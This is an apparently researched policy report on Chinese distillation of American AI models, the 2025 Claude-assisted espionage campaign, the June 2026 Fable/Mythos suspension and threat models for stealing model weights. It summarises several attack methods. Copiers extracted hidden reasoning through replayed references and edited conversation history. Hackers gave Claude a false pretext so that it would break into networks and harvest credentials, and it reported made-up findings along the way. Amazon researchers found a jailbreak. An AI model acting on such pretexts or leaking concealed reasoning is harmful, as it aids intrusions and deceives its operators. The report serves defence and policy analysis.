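| DeepSeek | reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Moonshot | reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| MiniMax | reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
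| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic had told American lawmakers in a June letter that it counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are right, Alibaba sent at least 122 million requests in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the reported peak.

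According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One of its users, whom Anthropic thinks probably worked with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Anthropic, an American company, could describe this footage only because Moonshot had sent it to Claude.

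Outsiders cannot check these counts, which come from Anthropic's own logs. The company says it linked the February campaigns to particular laboratories through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the companies it accuses and argues in the same report that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to chips. But evidence of the practice itself also comes from Alibaba, whose researchers wrote in an April 2025 paper that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

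### Errors in the advisory

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the advisory calls "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then.

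The agencies may have meant later versions as well. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 in August, and released further versions of V3 that autumn. That would explain why the list includes GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but then "mid-2025" is wrong, because neither model was on sale by then. Either way, the list is not evidence that American models were essential to the original R1, whose release caused the most alarm in the United States.

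The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could run itself, without an account or a transfer station. The company may well have trained on the model's answers, but this would not be the unauthorised access the advisory is about.

A more serious difficulty is the agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about five weeks later, in mid-July, and customers had no access to Fable for part of that time. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt that Z.ai abandoned. The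 agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks, but they have not said what it is.

These errors make the advisory unreliable on which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but Chinese papers and Anthropic's logs separately support the general accusation.

### What the answers cost

The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That can be checked roughly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's abilities into another model. In 2025 Anthropic's list price for its mid-sized Sonnet models was $15 per million output tokens. At that price:

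4,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $60,000.

This is about 1% of $5.6 million. Nine billion tokens would cost $135,000, and a transfer station might charge a tenth of that. The prompts would add to the bill, but paying for "billions of tokens" would still barely change DeepSeek's total. The $5.6 million figure is misleading mainly because it covers the computing for V3's final training and leaves out the research and experiments that came before.

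The low cost also worries American developers, because a copier pays for the answers but not for the work that made them good. Larger campaigns are expensive, however. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, worth roughly $23 million to $57 million at $15 per million tokens. A company probably wouldn't collect that much unless it expected a substantial benefit.

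### How much of China's progress it explains

The security agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. In February, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Kratsios conceded that the copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

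Epoch AI, a research group, tried to estimate how much distillation helps. It compared R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On a mathematics benchmark, R1 scored 97.3% and a distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 92.8%. On graduate-level science questions they scored 71.5% and 49.1%, so the smaller model came much closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation lets a developer reach a given level with several times less computing. But Anthropic alone had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation would narrow the gap but not close it.

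Sceptics point out that developers now get much of a model's ability later in training, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to make these attempts itself, so a teacher model cannot supply them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that a teacher's answers only help the student get started, by letting it succeed occasionally so that training has some success to strengthen. Even this help is optional, because DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning without any such examples, though that version was less efficient to train and behaved a little oddly. Beren adds that American companies get similar help by paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts to hire.

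Imitation also works worst on long tasks. A model trained to copy another model's successful attempts sees few mistakes and so learns little about recovering from them. If it makes an unrecoverable mistake at 1% of steps, it will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a 200-step task about 13% of the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) warns that distilled models can therefore approach frontier models' benchmark scores without matching their ability to recover from mistakes. This weakens the argument from the narrowing gap between American and Chinese scores, since some of that narrowing may not carry over to real work.

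Beren and Lambert have both trained models on other models' answers, so they know the technique well but also have some interest in it staying respectable. In February Lambert called DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible because it involved only 150,000 exchanges, but by Anthropic's count DeepSeek made 80 times as many in two weeks of July. That weakens part of his case, though not his argument about reinforcement learning, which does not depend on those numbers. However, copiers can use a teacher model for more than its answers. Anthropic says that Z.ai had Claude write tasks, build tests and grade outputs, and that Alibaba used it to help develop environments for reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that such grading adds much.

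The best evidence would come from cutting the companies off, which American developers had begun to do by November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Beren had predicted in June that losing access would not hamper Chinese laboratories much. The delay is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the explanation comes from one anonymous person and Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that month. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November and will make it harder to separate the effect of losing access to American models from the effect of chip restrictions.

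Distillation probably saves Chinese companies months of work and a good deal of computing, especially when they enter a field where American models are far ahead, but it does not replace the engineering that follows. The savings probably vary between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that independent laboratories would suffer most from losing access, because large technology companies have rich data of their own. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

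### China's reply

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "self-reliance" and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's development and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Neither official's statement addresses the accounts or exchanges that Anthropic counted.

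Chinese officials had been more specific in private. AsiaOne reports that when American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Distillation is legal and common, and American laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The rule Chinese companies most clearly broke is in the terms of service, which forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. On this view the dispute is commercial, and an American company could sue for breach of contract. The Chinese companies obtained Claude's answers without breaking into Anthropic's servers, which a thief of weights would have to do. American developers also did not always treat the rule as a matter of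 national security. Lambert recalls that academics used to worry about breaking it, and says that companies took no action against small developers who did.

The methods of access are harder to excuse. Anthropic says the proxy services use stolen credit cards and API keys, which goes beyond breaking contract terms. Using deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that a model's owner has hidden is also closer to espionage than saving the answers the owner sells.

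The evidence for a state operation is thin. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to distil American models, according to AsiaOne. Moonshot's handling of its customers' data also suggests that the state doesn't control it closely, because a security service would be unlikely to let military surveillance footage go to Anthropic. The government may know about the copying and be happy to benefit from it, and the advisory claims no more than that. If so, Washington can reasonably press Beijing to stop the companies, but it has no public grounds for treating the copying as an attack by the Chinese state.

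So far the United States has treated this copying much like a trade dispute. A bill in Congress would create a public list of companies that extract American models and allow the president to freeze their assets. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation.

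### Countermeasures and honest users

American developers mostly try to stop copiers by denying them access. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns in accounts and requests, bans the accounts it links to a campaign and can demand proof of identity. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool. Uren expects the grey market to survive anything short of an outright ban on access, because too many people make money from it.

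Hiding a model's reasoning limits what a copier with access can collect. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning, along with an encrypted reference that lets the API find the original when the conversation continues. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another laboratory tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Changing the earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and Anthropic has since stopped many customers from doing so. According to an Anthropic support page, the restriction covers all API accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

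Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to find the step where the model went wrong. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that reasoning text shows how a model reached its answer and helps people to trust it.

More drastically, the agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, so that the stolen data is worth less. Jiang's experiment suggests that simple versions of this do little. Rewording the teacher's answers had no clear effect on the student, which scored 69.4% in mathematics after the heaviest rewording and 67.8% without any. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten but barely changed its mathematics and programming scores. Jiang tested a copier who kept every answer, whereas the advisory says that Chinese companies check the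 quality of what they collect to detect such defences, so they would discard many of the wrong answers.

Researchers have found stronger defences. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports reducing student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% by rewriting the teacher model's reasoning. But *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that a defence can keep the teacher's final answers correct while making its reasoning unnatural or useless. A test that checks only final answers will miss this damage to customers.

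A company that alters its answers to suspected copiers risks misleading honest customers too. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 copiers and 990 honest customers. Proxy networks make such mistakes more likely by mixing copiers' requests with other people's. Honest customers are also less likely than copiers to notice the altered answers, since few test every answer. TNW objects that customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way to know. If the company openly refused their requests instead, they could at least complain or go elsewhere.

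Anthropic had already tried secrecy for a related purpose. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would perform worse on requests about building frontier models, without telling the user. Its measures against distillation were visible, and the hidden ones would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) within days that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the hidden measures visible. It explained that it had hidden them because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to build well, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer honest users by mistake (Willison (2026)). Three months later, the agencies recommended hidden changes for suspected copiers, which involves the same choice between visible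 and hidden measures but puts far more accounts under suspicion.

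## Chinese use of restricted American models: the 2025 hacking campaign and the June 2026 suspension

Copiers want a model's ordinary answers, so their main difficulty is getting enough accounts. Hackers can manage with fewer, but they have to get the model to do work that its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to do such work in 2025. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models after Amazon researchers found a way past one model's safeguards. According to one press report, the government also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access.

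### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

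The hackers chose the targets and built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. They hid the overall purpose from Claude and gave it a false but lawful-sounding reason for the work, much as the hackers in Taiwan did the following July. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported to a human, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, it collected passwords, tested which systems each one opened, copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. It kept notes on every stage, so the hackers could resume after a break or hand the work to someone else. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed some of their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

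The volume of activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with humans making perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. It bases the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, but does not show the calculation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest tasks and the longest with the longest, humans contributed only 3% to 5% of the time in these examples, less than the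 10% to 20% of the work that Anthropic's estimate implies. The estimate must therefore be based on something other than time, or include work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets. It is also unclear whether it includes the effort of building the attack program.

Claude also contributed less of the skill than its share of the work suggests. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which already automated much of the work. The newer element was a model that chose which tool to run next, read the results and continued for hours without human input.

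Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check all its output. Such errors can slow an intruder down, and repeated failed logins may alert the target. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

When a security company exposes a hacking group, it usually publishes technical traces such as internet addresses, domain names and fingerprints of malicious files. Defenders can search their own networks for these traces, and other researchers can compare them with earlier attacks to check whether the company blamed the right group. Critics complained that Anthropic published no such traces. Its report also names no victims and does not explain why the company believes the hackers were Chinese or that a state sponsored them.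 In a shorter summary, Anthropic says only that it has "high confidence" in this conclusion.

The summary originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic offered as evidence that humans could not have done the work by hand. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original figure was hundreds of times too high. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, so it supports the same conclusion, but the mistake gave readers a reason to doubt a report they had to take largely on trust.

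Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. Its report urges security teams to use AI for defence and mentions that the company's own investigators relied heavily on Claude. But the report is also unflattering to Anthropic, which admitted that its safeguards had failed for long enough to let several intrusions succeed, and that its model had made things up while working.

Anthropic had the hackers' requests in its logs, so it was well placed to know what they asked Claude to do and what Claude did. It was less able to know what happened inside the victims' networks, and its logs could not directly show who employed the hackers. Its description of Claude's work therefore deserves more confidence than its claim about state sponsorship. Publishing malicious files might have added little, since the group mostly used public tools, but publishing the addresses the group connected from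 would have given other researchers something to check. Anthropic says it shared information privately with the authorities and industry partners.

Using Claude also exposed the hackers, because it gave an American company a record of their targets and methods, which the company could pass to the authorities. They may have been careless, or they may have found Claude so much better than anything they could run themselves that they accepted the risk.

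### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme intended to let defenders fix flaws before attackers found them. The programme later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA was also using the model, although its parent department, the Pentagon, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

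China had no authorised access to Anthropic's Mythos. A Chinese think tank asked for access in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear of the model in China, even as the country promotes open AI abroad. The request shows that someone in China wanted to use Mythos, and it suggests that the think tank didn't already have access, though other Chinese organisations might have.

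An online group gained access to Mythos without permission. This was a failure of access control, and the group didn't need a copy of the weights. Such failures are hard to prevent once many people have accounts. Suppose 150 organisations each let 20 people use a model, and each person has a one in a thousand chance of losing or sharing a password. The chance that at least one of the 3,000 does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The owner can still watch for unusual activity and close the account, so an intruder may not keep access for long. The group's success makes it more plausible that a foreign intelligence service could have done the same, but it is not evidence that one did.

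### Senator Warner and the NSA's test

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before release. *The Economist* quoted him, and people on social media turned the remark into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

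The breach was an authorised exercise. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor, wrote that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, in which an organisation's own testers attack its systems to find weaknesses. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Joshi also regretted quoting Warner without caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

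*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives the most precise correction. A US official told the Associated Press on 23 June that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The official said Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

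The official confirmed that the test took place and that Mythos quickly found flaws in highly secure systems, but not that the model broke into them, let alone into "almost all" of them. The corrections come from one or more anonymous officials, whose government would not want people to think its secret networks are easy to enter. But the corrected version is more plausible, because finding a flaw is only the first step towards using it.

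Even if Warner was right, a foreign intelligence service with access to Mythos could not simply have repeated the exercise. The NSA's testers had permission to examine the networks, but outsiders would first have to reach them, and governments generally keep classified networks off the internet. The result is more worrying for ordinary companies and public services, whose systems are connected to the internet and usually less well defended.

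### The launch and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic did expect people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only a particular kind of answer.

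Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, soon reported a bypass. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* Mythos model (Nolan, 2026) compiles accounts from several news organisations. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

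Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. On one call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

The order arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday, Washington time. The Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. White House officials told *Politico* that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls were about a flaw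 in the safeguards and nobody described it as a national security threat.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had classified the models as cyber weapons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls can apply inside the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, and many requests came from other companies' software rather than directly from people, so it shut down both models for everyone.

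The order was directed at foreigners, but it also cut off American users. Some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos 5, although one of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

### How serious was the bypass?

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code demonstrating the exploit. If this is right, a Chinese hacker could already have got equivalent answers from a Chinese model such as Kimi.

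Fable's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic had deliberately made them block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a mistake would be less likely to let a dangerous one through. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had got past some of this extra blocking but had not reached the abilities that the filters were meant to protect.

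More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders also asked the government to lift the order. According to the Associated Press, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take good tools away from defenders without a good reason. Their assessment of the models is consistent with Anthropic's retests, but it is in tension with the company's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model.

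The government had a reasonable argument too. Anthropic compared other models with the answers in Amazon's report, but those answers show only the least that the technique could achieve. A patient attacker might adapt the technique to get something worse, and officials could not quickly tell how much worse. Acting too late could have done more harm than a short suspension. That argument supports asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable for a few days, but it does less to explain an order that let any American keep using the model, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

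Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so its agreement would be important evidence, but this is Anthropic's account of what CAISI found.

### The return and its conditions

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In a letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

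By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, and Fable shows the user a notice when this happens.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to the return. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and help write standards for later models. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It will also tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and send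 it threat reports before publication. The company promised staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a common industry security standard.

Some of this built on nearly two years of cooperation, but the suspension changed the terms on which Anthropic offered it. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. During the suspension, an official told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. After seeing Fable withdrawn in an evening, other developers had good reason to treat the voluntary system as compulsory.

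Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. It has also begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since Amazon reported it two days after the launch. An agreed scale would not have settled the dispute between Amodei and the White House, but it would have let them argue about specific criteria instead of whether the bypass was serious.

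### Was China the reason?

The day after the order, the news site Semafor reported that suspected Chinese access had contributed to the decision (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different explanation that day.

| Account | Reason for the order | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor | Partly a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos | One unnamed person familiar with the matter |
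| David Sacks | A jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amodei had refused to fix | Sacks, in a public post |
| Anthropic | A narrow jailbreak, with no mention of Chinese access by the White House | The company's statement and a spokesperson |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sacks and Anthropic agree that the jailbreak prompted the order, but disagree about how serious it was. Semafor's source said that China was part of the reason, so the jailbreak could have been another part. Anthropic's spokesperson said only that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak and the export controls. The government could have suspected Chinese access without telling the company, especially if the information was classified.

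Semafor could not say who the group was, how it had reached the model or how the White House had found out. The claim also changed as other outlets repeated it. Albergotti wrote that a group was suspected of having accessed Mythos. Nolan describes Semafor as reporting that the group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found, which would mean access to Fable. The Next Web describes only a concern that such a group "might gain access" to Mythos through the jailbreak, and warns readers to treat this as reported rather than confirmed. All three versions go back to anonymous sources, so the repetition adds no evidence.

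The government's actions fit Sacks's account better. The order covered all foreigners, while Anthropic already prohibited use from within China. It named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and, according to Anthropic, did not restrict the company's other models. If a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos Preview in the spring, an order limited to the newer models would not have cut off that access. The government lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique and promised closer cooperation. China does not appear in the published conditions. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, also said the order was meant to keep infrastructure safe. This evidence suggests that any suspicion about China was not the main reason for the order, though it does not rule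 one out.

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and some observers suspected a different motive for the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but he has often clashed with Anthropic and is not a neutral witness.

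### What would confirm Chinese access

"Access" could mean several things. A Chinese customer might have used Fable 5 through a reseller, with its safeguards working. This is likely, given the size of the grey market, and would not be especially alarming. A hacker might have used Fable with its safeguards bypassed, or used Mythos itself through a Glasswing partner's account. The most serious possibility is theft of the weights, which none of the reports alleges.

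The first evidence to look for is a record of the use on Anthropic's servers. The company keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days, so when the order arrived three days after the launch, it should still have had everything users had sent. If the government had supplied an account name, an internet address or even an approximate time, Anthropic could have checked it against those records. For Mythos, the company would also need to know who was supposed to be using each partner's account, because someone logging in with a stolen password would otherwise look like a legitimate user.

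Connecting the user to China would take more than a Chinese internet address. Students and hobbyists in China use Claude through proxies, and a competent intelligence service would make its traffic appear to come from somewhere else. The evidence would be stronger if the user had paid through an account, or connected through a server, that investigators had already linked to a known hacking group. Showing that the group worked for the state would probably require intercepted messages, a defector or the group's own records.

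Investigators would also have to establish what the user obtained. Asking Mythos to summarise a novel would breach the access rules but do little harm to American security. A request to find flaws in an electricity company's software would be much more serious, and a matching attack on that company soon afterwards would strengthen the case.

An intelligence agency may be unable to reveal its source for such access, but it could still say which model was involved, roughly when the access took place and how confident it is, or let an allied agency examine the evidence. The agencies later accused Moonshot of taking data from Fable 5, but that accusation was about copying a publicly available model, so it does not confirm that a Chinese group had got into Mythos by June.

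### How allies reacted

The order treated citizens of allied countries the same as Chinese citizens. Politicians in those countries mostly concluded that their countries depended too heavily on American companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers, Fortune reported. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and the internet, and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call".

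The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building its own competitive AI.

The order also shut out UK AISI, according to Straight Arrow. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it was one of the few bodies outside the United States that could have judged how serious Amazon's bypass was. Its independent view might have been useful to both Anthropic and the White House while they disagreed about the bypass.

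Organisations in allied countries were also slower to get Mythos 5 back. The partial release on 26 June was for American organisations, and when the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international Glasswing partners could regain access. This gives a foreign hospital or power company a reason to run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody can withdraw it. In June 2026, several of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

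## How a state could steal a model's weights

The June 2026 order worked within hours because Anthropic could cut off everyone who used Fable or Mythos. A state that had already copied the weights could have ignored the order and kept running the model without Fable's classifiers or Anthropic's monitoring.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own report, Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become more attractive to rivals. This is because identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder for them to get what they want by posing as customers.

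### What a thief would still lack

A thief needs computers to run the model, but perhaps not many. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, could hold it and have about 128 gigabytes left for the data it processes. An intelligence service looking for software flaws could do a great deal with a few dozen such servers. Offering the model to millions of customers would take whole data centres, and American limits on chip exports would make those harder for China to build.

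The thief would also need software that divides the model among the chips and feeds it requests. Products such as Claude Code add tools that let the model edit files and run programs, and the thief would have to rebuild these too. A country with companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot has engineers who already do this work, so missing software would probably delay the country by only weeks.

The thief's more lasting problem would be not knowing how to train a successor. Weights do not record which data the developer rejected, which experiments failed or how it kept a long training run stable. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Stealing the best American model would close a gap like that in a day, but the gap would start to reopen with the next American release. The thief could slow this by using the stolen model to write research code, or by distilling it into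 its own models with the token probabilities that an API withholds. A theft is therefore most useful to a state whose own developers are already strong.

### RAND's attackers and their methods

RAND's 2024 study is the usual reference for how such a theft might happen and what would prevent it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state that can put a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in the weaker classes can.

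The study lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four concern ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten and poorly guarded copy of the weights. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, including flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

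RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that has prepared for criminals may never have considered them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their opinions varied much more on attacks that use physical entry, suppliers or spies, which academics study less and fewer attackers attempt. They did agree that insiders are a serious risk.

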